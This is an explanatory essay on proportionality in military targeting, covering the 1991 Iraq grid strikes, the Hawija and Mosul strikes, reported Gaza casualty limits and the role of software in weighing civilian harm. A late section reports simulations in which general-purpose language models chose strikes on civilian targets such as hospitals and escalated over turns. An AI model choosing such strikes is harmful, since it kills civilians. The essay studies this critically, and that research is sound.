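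In 1991, coalition bombing in Iraq shut down most of the country's electricity supply and, with it, much of its water and sewage treatment. A household survey published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1992 estimated that about 47,000 more young children than normal died between January and August 1991. The researchers attributed the increase to the war and trade sanctions together, so the figure does not show how many of these deaths resulted from the strikes on the grid.

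### Which indirect effects the law counts

Additional Protocol I defines a disproportionate attack by the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that "may be expected" from it. The text does not distinguish direct from indirect harm or set a time limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states conclude that attackers must count all harm they could reasonably foresee from the information available to them.

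The Pentagon takes a narrower view. Under its Law of War Manual, attackers must count foreseeable "immediate or direct harms" but may disregard remote ones. For example, if destroying a power station would cut power to a hospital and patients would die very soon afterward, the attacker must count those deaths. The attacker need not count the jobs lost when a tank factory is destroyed. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* compares this view with the broader one and suggests that the Pentagon revise its position, which it left in place when it updated the manual in July 2023.

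The Pentagon counts some indirect effects, as the hospital example shows, and the ICRC does not ask attackers to count speculative ones. Neither would count lost wages, because the rule covers only death, injury and damage to objects. In the hypothetical town, both would count patients who die when the hospital fails on the third day. They disagree about the people who die of disease in the third week, whose deaths are foreseeable but slow to occur.

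The manual defends its limit by arguing that remote harm is hard to predict and that other people's actions may prevent or worsen it. For example, a commander can't know whether the enemy will send fuel to a hospital or keep it for tanks. The manual also places the main responsibility for protecting civilians on whoever controls the territory.

These are good reasons for caution about a forecast, but they don't justify ignoring harm just because it is slow. If a city had a cholera outbreak after its last long power cut, another outbreak is easier to foresee than a sudden failure of well-maintained hospital generators. If the enemy plainly won't help civilians, its duty to do so doesn't make the harm unforeseeable. The broad view fits the treaty's wording better, provided attackers are held only to what they could have learned with feasible effort.

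In 2022 the United States joined a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. The states that endorsed it agreed to take account of indirect effects they can reasonably foresee. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it gives an American reviewer a reason to report the risk of disease even if her legal adviser considers it too remote for the proportionality test.

### Bridges and power grids

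Soldiers and civilians often use the same bridges, power stations and telephone networks, which lawyers call dual-use objects. IHL has no separate category for them. A bridge that carries ammunition can be a military objective even if most of its traffic is civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of the bridge itself then counts as civilian damage, but civilian deaths and injuries that result from the loss can count under either view.

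Suppose 5,000 civilians a day cross the bridge and the nearest alternative adds 90 minutes to the journey. Under both views, the attacker must count the civilians on the bridge when the bomb lands and the damage to a civilian water main under the road. If the only hospital is on the far bank, some emergency patients will foreseeably die on the detour. The broad view counts these deaths. Under the US view, a lawyer could argue that the deaths are immediate, because the first may occur that day, or that they are remote, because nobody has fallen ill yet. Neither view counts the income lost by farmers who can no longer reach the market.

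When the target is part of a power grid, the reviewer should first ask what the attack would achieve. A military headquarters, like a hospital, can run on reserve fuel, and armies usually have more of it. If the headquarters in the invented town has 14 days of fuel, a ten-day power cut will not shut it down, but the hospital will close on the third day. The strike may then offer no definite military advantage, in which case the power station is not a military objective.

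If the army does depend on the grid, the attacker must still look for a less harmful method, such as cutting only the line to the headquarters. In 1999 NATO aircraft dropped graphite filaments that short-circuited parts of the Yugoslav grid without destroying the power stations. An outage that ends before the hospital's reserves run out may harm no patients, but repeated outages every few days could exhaust those reserves.

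### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a complex of sheds in Hawija, an Iraqi city held by Islamic State (ISIS), which used the sheds to make car bombs. The explosives inside detonated and destroyed much of the surrounding area. At least 70 civilians died, according to the Dutch commission of inquiry, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026). PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed victims in the city, counts at least 85.

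The target was a military objective, and the planners knew a good deal about it. According to the main report of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), US analysts located the complex in December 2014, with three residential districts in a half-circle around it. The analysts recorded about six detections of home-made explosives there in April and May, but no quantities. U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) records that the CIA agreed with the target choice and noted the risk to the adjacent residential neighbourhood.

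The first plan used five 500-pound bombs and produced a "high" estimate. The coalition's cutoff was zero civilian casualties, so the planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five smaller ones. The estimate fell to one casualty by day (the site's guard) and none at night. The only structure they expected to damage outside the target was a shed, according to The Intercept (2022), which drew on documents released to the New York Times.

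The Dutch officers who could veto the strike objected to the planned time of nine in the evening, when people would be outdoors in the cooler air, and had it moved to about midnight. This was a sensible precaution against the bombs' direct effects, but it offered little protection to people asleep in the nearby houses if the factory exploded.

The first bomb to hit did not explode. The next one caused an explosion whose visible shock wave reached more than 750 feet (about 230 metres). US analysts counted 136 destroyed buildings, 25 of them in a residential area about 500 feet north of the target. Some of the people living there and in the industrial zone had fled other parts of Iraq.

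#### Whether the explosion was foreseeable

The planners correctly followed the US method, which leaves out secondary explosions. The instruction in force at the time required commanders to remain aware of the risk but included no way to calculate it. Software that automated the method would have produced the same estimate of zero.

The U.S. Army Central investigator found the strike lawful. He compared it with 13 other recent attacks on bomb factories, none of which had caused collateral damage, and concluded that nobody had reason to expect such a large explosion. Dutch prosecutors also decided that the harm was unforeseeable. Yet the investigator wrote that attackers should assume that a strike on such a factory will cause secondary explosions "to some degree". The dispute is therefore about whether the planners should have foreseen such a large explosion.

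Thirteen strikes without a disaster are limited evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, there would have been about a one in four chance that all 13 passed without one. A 10 per cent risk of killing 70 people amounts to seven expected deaths, whereas the official estimate was zero. Some of the 13 strikes took place after Hawija, so the planners had fewer than 13 cases to learn from.

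The Dutch commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the quantity of explosives before the strike. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had assessed the possible effect of secondary explosions, but the commission could not find any such assessment. CENTCOM said that it normally consulted these experts only for sensitive targets, such as chemical plants, and that it had no information suggesting such a large quantity of explosives. An Iraqi informant told the commission that two tanker trucks had arrived shortly before the strike, but he did not know what was in them.

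Airwars reads documents released in 2020 as evidence that the Dutch officer with the veto knew the risk might be greater than estimated. Two officers shared that role, and both told the commission that they had not assessed secondary explosions separately and did not consider it their job. Neither officer had a lawyer or an intelligence specialist at the command centre in Qatar, although Denmark had sent both kinds of specialist from the start.

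The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. It also found that both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, and that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and homes nearby. The commission's conclusion seems fairer than the investigator's because, although the exact size of the explosion was unpredictable, a car-bomb factory should be expected to contain a lot of explosives.

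A reviewer could have tested the plan without knowing how much explosive was stored. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A store with 1,000 times as much explosive as the bomb would therefore extend the danger about ten times as far, over about 100 times the area. If the blast from the largest plausible store would reach the houses, the planners needed better intelligence, a different place to attack the vehicles, or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

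Even under the narrower US view of indirect effects, they would not have been excused from this, because the explosion was immediate. The case depended on what they could foresee.

#### A second case and the aftermath

A smaller secondary explosion can be just as deadly when people are inside the target. In March 2017 a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two ISIS snipers in a house in Mosul where many civilians were sheltering. Planners expected to damage no more than 20 per cent of the building, according to the US investigation (KPBS, 2017), but all of it collapsed and more than 100 civilians died. Investigators concluded that ISIS had placed explosives in the house, with more than four times the explosive weight of the bomb. A reviewer has little reason to expect explosives in a house, unlike in a bomb factory, so the better chance of avoiding these deaths was to find out who was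 inside.

The strike in Hawija damaged roads and water pipelines, and Airwars later reported that the industrial area was still short of water and electricity. The city's mayor said that less than 40 per cent of the buildings had been rebuilt.

Analysts relying on the pilots' report could have missed even the immediate harm. The pilots had seen damage around the target, but answered "no" for each of the six bombs when asked about collateral damage or civilian casualties. If analysts use such reports to assess a strike on another bomb factory, Hawija will look like another safe strike. The Dutch defence ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video taken the morning after the strike, but the video turned up at an air base in March 2025. It showed destruction in the residential districts.

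The Dutch government apologised in 2025, and its defence minister travelled to Iraq to apologise in person in January 2026. PAX's *Dutch minister of defense travels to Hawija to apologise* reports planned spending of about 10 million euros on community projects.

### Objects with extra protection

Some objects have protection that a reviewer must consider in addition to proportionality. The table summarises the main treaty rules.

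| Object | Extra rule | What the reviewer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Loses protection only through acts harmful to the enemy outside its medical role, and after a warning with time to stop where appropriate | What the acts were; whether the warning went unheeded |
| Cultural property | No attack unless military necessity imperatively requires it | That no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage |
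| Objects indispensable to survival, such as crops and waterworks | No attack to deny civilians their use; no attack that would starve civilians or force them to leave, even if the object directly supports military action | Who depends on the object; what else they could eat or drink |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | No attack that may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, with narrow exceptions | A flood or radiation forecast; whether an exception applies |
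| Natural environment | No attack expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage | A specialist's forecast of the area, duration and severity |

The Geneva Conventions, which bind every state, protect hospitals. A hospital does not lose this protection by treating wounded soldiers or storing small arms taken from them, because neither is an act harmful to the enemy. The ICRC wants attackers to count incidental harm to military hospitals and wounded soldiers, but the Pentagon excludes them from the proportionality test, a difference that Just Security discusses. A US estimate of incidental harm may therefore leave out a military clinic beside the target even if the analyst knows it is there.

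The main treaty on cultural property is the 1954 Hague Convention. The United States has joined it but not its 1999 protocol, under which an officer commanding at least a battalion must normally decide whether to attack such property. A museum's protection does not depend on how many people are inside, so an estimate of zero casualties at night cannot establish whether the attack is lawful.

The rule on objects indispensable to survival matters most for chains of effects like the one in the invented town. The treaty lists drinking water installations but not power stations. Because the list is only illustrative, a lawyer could argue that the rule also covers a power station that the waterworks needs to run. Even if the lawyer is wrong, the reviewer would still count the resulting deaths under proportionality.

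Outside the exceptions, the treaty prohibits any attack on a dam or nuclear power station that may release the water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses, whatever the military advantage. The same limit applies to attacks on nearby military objectives, such as a radar on top of a dam. The United States does not accept this rule as customary law and applies proportionality and precautions instead. The ICRC's study of customary law found a weaker duty to take "particular care".

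A reviewer assessing a strike on a dam also has to consider effects both upstream and downstream. The collapse of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in June 2023 flooded towns downstream and drained the upstream reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. The operators had other water and avoided an accident, but a flood map alone would not have shown the danger.

The environmental rule has a high threshold because the damage must meet all three criteria: widespread, long-term and severe. The treaty's negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. The United States also denies that this rule is customary law. A burning fuel depot will rarely meet the threshold, but its smoke may still injure people whom the reviewer must count.

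### What dependency models can do

Engineers use infrastructure-dependency models to predict how one failure causes others. They list the facilities in an area and record what each one needs, where those supplies come from and how long its reserves last. The model removes the damaged facility and simulates what happens hour by hour. Whenever a facility runs out of something it needs, the model marks it as failed and checks everything that depends on it. This method produced the 60-hour limit for the hospital in the invented town, and software can repeat the calculation for thousands of facilities.

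The difficult part of predicting a strike's indirect effects is getting the data. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities whose owners had never registered them as critical. The cuts reduced the gas supply to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. A model built from the official register would have omitted the same facilities. An attacker outside a hostile country is likely to have poorer records, and fuel and water levels change every day.

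Tests on storms and earthquakes can show whether a model correctly predicts which services fail. They are a poorer test of whether it predicts how long services stay down in a war, because repair crews may come under fire and spare parts may not arrive. No published test appears to compare a military tool's forecasts with the illness and deaths that followed real strikes. Until one does, a reviewer can use such a model to find dependencies she might have missed, but should not rely on the number of deaths it predicts.

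Large language models could help build the map by searching utility reports, news of past power cuts and hospital documents, but they can also produce plausible links that are false, such as a pipe that does not exist. The reviewer should ask for the document behind each important link and have an engineer check any link that lacks one.

A model trained on blast damage can't estimate the indirect and delayed effects of a strike, however accurate it is. xBD, a widely used public dataset, pairs satellite images from before and after disasters and sorts buildings into four classes, from "no damage" to "destroyed". A hospital that has closed for lack of water still has its roof and walls, so its correct label is "no damage".

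## Judging whether expected harm is excessive

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed that a missile store is a military objective and has chosen the weapon and time of attack that would destroy it with the least harm. She still expects the strike to kill eight people in the flats next door, so she has to decide whether eight deaths would be excessive compared with what the attacker would gain by destroying the store. She can't decide this from the collateral damage estimate alone, because it forecasts only the harm and not the gain.

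Additional Protocol I states the proportionality rule twice in nearly the same words. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon attacks to refrain from launching any such attack.

### The wording of the rule

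The word "expected" ties the test to what the attacker could foresee. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a digest of the Galić judgment by the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY), notes that the rule does not refer to the damage an attack actually caused. A reckless strike can therefore be unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody, and the deaths of people whom nobody could have known about do not necessarily make a strike unlawful. Broude and Levy note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (2019) that investigators may consider only the information available when the decision was made.

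"Anticipated" likewise means that the military advantage is judged by what the attacker reasonably expected. An attacker who reasonably expects to find a general in a bunker does not break the rule merely because the general left an hour earlier. But uncertainty must be counted for both the advantage and the civilian harm. If there is only an even chance that the general is there, a summary that counts his full value but discounts civilian deaths for uncertainty will be biased towards the strike.

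The advantage must also be "concrete and direct". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty takes this to mean substantial and relatively close, so attackers should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Removing 40 missiles from next week's fighting qualifies, but lowering the enemy's morale does not. The advantage can arise somewhere other than the target. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the treaty that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. On that reading, bombing a bridge to draw defenders away from a landing beach can offer a real advantage even if the attacker has no other need to destroy the bridge.

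The treaty does not define "excessive". Whether harm is excessive depends on the military advantage expected from the strike, so two deaths may be excessive for destroying one lorry while fifty may not be for stopping missiles about to hit a city. The rule does not compare the number of dead on each side of a war, although politicians and journalists often use "proportionate" that way. A manual on air and missile warfare prepared at Harvard describes excess as a significant imbalance between the harm and the advantage, which helps a little, but someone still has to decide what is significant. The International Criminal Court's statute sets a higher standard for prosecution, requiring the harm to be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage. A reviewer should not use that standard, because she must refuse a strike even if the excess is too slight to convict anyone.

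### The reasonable military commander

In the Galić case, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place could have expected if she had made reasonable use of what she knew. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable military commander standard, a name taken from the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the same tribunal. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value civilian lives and military advantage differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. It still left the weighing to a reasonable commander.

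The ICTY judges applied the test to the shelling of a football match in a Sarajevo suburb in June 1993. About half of the victims were soldiers, so an attacker could claim to have aimed at them. But around 200 people were watching, many of them children, and the judges held that anyone planning the attack would clearly have expected excessive civilian harm. According to the ICTY, convicting a commander of launching a disproportionate attack also requires proof that he acted wilfully and knew the circumstances that made the harm foreseeable.

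The standard leaves room for honest disagreement, but it doesn't protect every sincere belief. A commander who accepts an estimate of zero without asking about the large unlabelled building beside the target has probably not made reasonable use of her information. Even if the estimate is right, she must still weigh it against the expected military advantage. The same estimate of eight civilian deaths may be acceptable if a weapons store holds 40 missiles that the enemy will fire tomorrow, hard to justify if the enemy moved most of them last week, and impossible to justify if the store is empty. The estimate is therefore only one input to the proportionality judgment, and a screen that shows a low number in green next to the word "proportionate" gives a conclusion based on the harm alone.

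### Casualty thresholds

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, gives two values for the former US casualty cutoff, both collected by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal from leaked documents and testimony. The cutoff was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes reportedly went to higher authority, up to the Secretary of Defense, at a cutoff of 35. Drinkall warns against reading such differences as a change in moral principles, because the number depended on place, period and mission.

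A cutoff determines who must approve a strike, but a strike below it can still be unlawful. Suppose the cutoff is 30 expected civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill 5 civilians to destroy one empty army lorry is below it, but the harm looks plainly excessive. Harm above the cutoff may not be excessive, for example if a strike expected to kill 40 civilians would stop a missile that would kill hundreds.

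Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that a fixed number tends to replace the case-by-case assessment it was meant to support, and that commanders may approve a calculation without scrutinizing it. She expects AI to make this worse by producing more estimates faster. The worry is reasonable, but removing the number also has a drawback. At Hawija, the cutoff of zero made the planners give up their first choice of bombs, though it then falsely reassured them about the second. A cutoff seems most useful for prompting a closer look, provided nobody treats a result below it as permission to strike.

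#### The figures reported for Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that early in the war the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Dorsey quotes one source from that report, who said the figure was 20 "even without special permission" and that in practice the principle of proportionality "did not exist". The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians.

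The IDF disputes the conclusion drawn from these figures. It told the Guardian, in a reply about Lavender, that its procedures require an assessment of the anticipated advantage and expected collateral damage for each target, and that it does not make these assessments by category. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

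Comparing Israel's limit of 20 expected civilian deaths with America's limit of 30 is misleading, because the American limit applied to a strike whatever its target, while the Israeli one reportedly applied to a strike on a single low-ranking fighter. What officers did when the estimate was below the limit matters more. The IDF maintains that they still weighed each strike, in which case the limit only determined who could approve it. If they instead approved everything under 20, as the source alleges, they were using the limit in place of the legal test. The order is consistent with both accounts, so records of strikes that officers refused at 5 or 10 expected deaths would be better evidence.

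Unlike the US cutoff, a limit that rises with the target's rank takes some account of military advantage, but only crudely. A junior fighter asleep at home has the same rank as one launching rockets, yet the military advantage of stopping them that day is very different.

### A certain loss and a small chance of a disaster

Most estimates reach the commander as one number, usually an average, which can hide differences that matter to her decision. Suppose two strikes would each destroy a command post of equal value, and each would kill an average of 15 civilians. Strike A would certainly kill 15 civilians who live above the command post. Strike B would kill no civilians unless people are sheltering in the basement next door. There is a 10 per cent chance that 150 people are there, and the strike would kill all of them.

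| | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 15 | 15 |
| Most likely deaths | 15 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 15 | 150 |

For strike A, the commander must decide whether the command post is worth 15 lives. For strike B, she should ask whether she would accept 150 deaths if the basement is full, and whether anyone can check it first. If a reliable check is possible and she cancels whenever people are inside, the average death toll falls from 15 to 0 and nine out of ten such strikes can still go ahead. Checking would not help the residents in strike A, though a smaller weapon might.

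The treaty doesn't say how probable a death must be before an attacker "expects" it. Weighting each outcome by its probability is a better reading than counting only outcomes that are more likely than not, which would put the expected harm of strike B at zero. An attacker could then treat ten such strikes as harmless, despite a 65 per cent chance that at least one would hit a full shelter. But even with probability weighting, a commander could approve strike B because 15 seems tolerable, without having considered the possibility of 150. She needs to see the range and the reason for it as well as the average.

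### Harm added up across strikes

Suppose a campaign has 100 strikes, each aimed at one fighter and each expected to kill 4 civilians. Each reviewer sees an estimate of 4, far below a cutoff of 30, so relatively junior commanders can approve all 100 strikes. The expected total is 400 civilian deaths, but unless someone adds up the estimates, nobody has to decide whether that total is acceptable.

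It is unsettled whether the law requires anyone to assess the combined civilian harm from a series of attacks. The treaty's proportionality rule concerns "an attack", which suggests judging each strike alone. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might, taken together, violate the law. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing was more cautious. It thought that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because the harm accumulates, but it accepted that the total number of civilian victims might be weighed against the goals of the campaign. There is also an argument that, for consistency, a state that counts the advantage of an operation as a whole should count the deaths the same way.

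Adding up the harm and advantage from many strikes does not always change whether the harm is excessive. If the hundredth strike brings as much advantage as the first, and the harm does not compound, then 400 civilian deaths for 100 fighters is the same ratio of harm to advantage as 4 deaths for one. The total matters when either condition fails. If the enemy unit can no longer fight after 60 strikes, the remaining 40 would kill 160 civilians for very little military advantage. A reviewer of strike 61 could catch this by asking what the strike adds now, but she will miss it if she relies on a value assigned to each fighter before the campaign began. Harm compounds when, for example, strikes destroy all four of a town's bakeries and people go hungry, although losing one bakery would not have caused hunger.

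Comparing total deaths with the total estimated across 100 strikes could also reveal a small bias that would seldom be detectable in a single strike. If each estimate is typically wrong by about 2 deaths in either direction, at random, the errors largely cancel and the total will probably be within about 40 of the expected 400. If each estimate is too low by 1, the true total is 500.

Software can easily add up the expected harm from many strikes, and this total matters more when software also proposes targets quickly. Ten times as many strikes a week, each with the same expected harm, would produce ten times the expected harm, even if each file looked the same as before. The New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 capped the number of civilians whom strikes in Gaza could endanger at 500 a day, and that the military removed the cap two days later. Israeli officials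 described the cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a specialist in IHL, told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota to fill. A daily total shows cumulative harm but, like any threshold, does not measure what the strikes achieve.

### Whether software could make the judgment

The main argument against letting software decide what is excessive is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. A program can compare them only if someone supplies an exchange rate. If an engineer values one destroyed missile at half a civilian life, the program will accept 20 deaths to destroy a store of 40 missiles. The engineer has in effect made the proportionality judgment months before the strike, without knowing about the store, the town or the stage of the war.

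A related objection is that a model trained on past strikes judges a new one by its resemblance to them, and so can miss important context. If the only unit that could fire the missiles surrendered this morning, and the training data contains nothing similar, the model may give the news no weight, though a commander would see at once that most of the strike's military advantage is gone. More data would help with familiar situations, but unfamiliar ones keep arising in war. Dorsey adds that such systems handle ambiguity and an adversary's intentions poorly, and both affect how much a strike is likely to achieve.

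The third objection would remain even if a program gave good answers. IHL places its duties on people, and a commander who approves a strike because a program rated it proportionate has not made that judgment herself. Commanders already depend on staff and lawyers, but a commander can ask a lawyer why eight deaths are acceptable and reject the reasons if they are bad, which she cannot do with a score.

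*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) shows that calculating proportionality can produce odd results. It simulates an operator and an AI system planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospital data links. The starting values are assumptions, such as 0.50 for the operator's expertise and 0.40 for her trust in the system. The "proportionality score" is slightly positive for the first half-hour. Then her trust collapses and the calculated military advantage turns negative, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has. But disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to the attacker whether or not the operator trusts her software. Although the simulation is only meant to demonstrate how people and software might adapt to each other, a reviewer who saw only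 the score could not notice this problem.

Defenders of a larger role for software can reply that these objections compare an ideal commander with a crude program. Real commanders are tired and hurried, and they differ from one another, so a civilian's survival may depend on which officer is on duty. Some lawyers have suggested that cautious limits, set in advance by people with time to think, could do better in some situations. This is a fair defence of limits that can only stop a strike or refer it to someone more senior, but it does not support using limits to approve a strike, for the reasons that apply to any threshold.

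Software can also inform the judgment without making it. It could show the range of possible deaths instead of the average, compare weapons, keep a running total, and retrieve earlier strikes on similar targets, including what they achieved and whom they killed. It could also flag when a commander is about to accept 12 deaths for a kind of target for which she refused to accept 5 last week. She might have a good reason, and a prompt would make her state it. The risk, as Dorsey notes, is that an initial number from a machine biases later judgments towards it.

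### How far experts agree

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how consistently people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and in the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

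*Unreliable Protection* uses three criteria of reliability: whether experts converged on similar answers, whether answers responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. According to its abstract, the experts and officers, unlike the public, responded well to relevant facts. But they did not agree on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Both findings can be true. Suppose one officer would accept 5 deaths for a minor target and 10 for an important one, and another would accept 50 and 100. Both respond sensibly to the target's importance, but their limits for any given strike differ by a factor of ten.

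In the study, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Daniel Statman, one of the researchers, helped draft the IDF's code of ethics, and an Israeli institute publicised the result, though neither fact makes it wrong. A more important limit is that the officers answered hypothetical questions years before the war in Gaza, so their answers can't show what either army does under fire. The study also used only two scenarios, and people who disagree about an exact number may still agree on extreme cases, such as 200 deaths to kill one sniper.

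Even so, critics of the software can't easily appeal to a shared military understanding of "excessive" if officers' answers are so far apart. Developers can't train a model to reproduce the experts' judgment either, because the experts don't share one. A model that averaged the two invented officers' answers would set the limit at 27.5 deaths for the minor target, which one officer would consider far too many and the other needlessly strict. Using such a model across an army would make decisions more uniform by imposing one contestable answer on every strike.

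Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, concludes that militaries should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. This is sensible because people who disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable can still agree that someone should have looked for a smaller weapon. But good process isn't enough, because an attacker can follow every step and still accept far too many deaths. The follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality* also expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance, and instead uses virtue ethics, which considers the character and attitudes of the person deciding. A commander who takes civilian lives seriously will look for ways to spare them even when she could defend the strike as it stands, but two such commanders may still accept different numbers of civilian deaths.

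### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall tested how large language models choose targets when nobody stops them, using 90 simulations of an air war. The simulations used three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each one, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran each model ten times in each region.

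The simulated casualty value for each dual-use or civilian target was the mean number of casualties in three historical attacks on similar places. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
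| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes varied widely between runs, and only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets, and the region made little difference overall. Across all three models, the average casualty value of dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems restrained early in a crisis may therefore become less so, and a single-question test would not reveal this change.

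The design probably affected these rates. As Drinkall acknowledges, making half of the options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. With six countries, 14 turns and three actions, each simulation allowed up to 252 choices, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were between 1 and 2 per cent of the maximum. That is still alarming when the list includes a hospital and a refugee camp, but it gives a different impression from "two in three". The companies have since released newer models, and Drinkall does not claim his results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

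Drinkall's scoring has a more basic limitation for proportionality, because he assigned no casualty value to strikes on military targets. Proportionality questions usually concern a lawful target with civilians nearby, such as a weapons factory beside a block of flats. A model that bombed such a factory at noon would score the same as one that waited until midnight. Deliberately bombing a hospital that has not lost its protection violates the rule of distinction, so harm is not weighed against advantage. Drinkall's casualty values also stay fixed regardless of the hour, the population density or any warning.

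The study is therefore better evidence of which kinds of target the models will choose than of whether they can recognise excessive harm. A more direct test, borrowing the method of De Wijze and colleagues, could give officers and models the same scenarios, vary the expected deaths or the value of the target, and check whether the answers change in the right direction. A model could pass this test by becoming more cautious as expected deaths rise, yet still accept far more or far fewer deaths than any particular commander would.

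## What human reviewers catch and miss

Dorsey observes that people often treat errors in an AI decision-support system as non-critical because they presume a human will correct them. Several experiments have tested how people respond to wrong machine advice, some in simulated targeting. Nearly all of them concern identification, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, so they provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would notice a school that the software had left off the map.

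### Too much trust, too little trust and too little data

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a furniture shop because the software labels it a missile storage site. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The staff at US Central Command who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records risked errors of omission.

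Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice despite good reason to think it is sound. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Too much trust in automation can also contribute to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, established practice favoured the automated settings, and three people died.

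A reviewer can also judge well and still be wrong because her data is incomplete. For example, her file might have a database entry for a naval building and a picture of its roof, but nothing to show that the building is now a school. Approving the target may be reasonable given that file. A useful check is to ask whether a careful colleague with the same file and unlimited time would also have approved the strike. If so, more scepticism about the software won't help unless it leads someone to look outside the file.

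To measure the two biases, researchers need to separate the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of wrong answers that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of right answers that a person does not follow. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer approves 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the right ones. Her decisions are 88 per cent accurate and her underreliance is 5 per cent, but her overreliance is 40 per cent. Overreliance matters most to civilians, and a unit that reported only accuracy would hide it.

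### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

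Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI advice in the easier rounds was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's changed to match it, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The margin of error for the cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages are lower because they include rounds where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone.

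This is encouraging, but the two groups differed in more than military training. In practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent of two-choice questions right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The public therefore had good reason to take advice, though the statistical adjustment should account for part of this difference in skill. The public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

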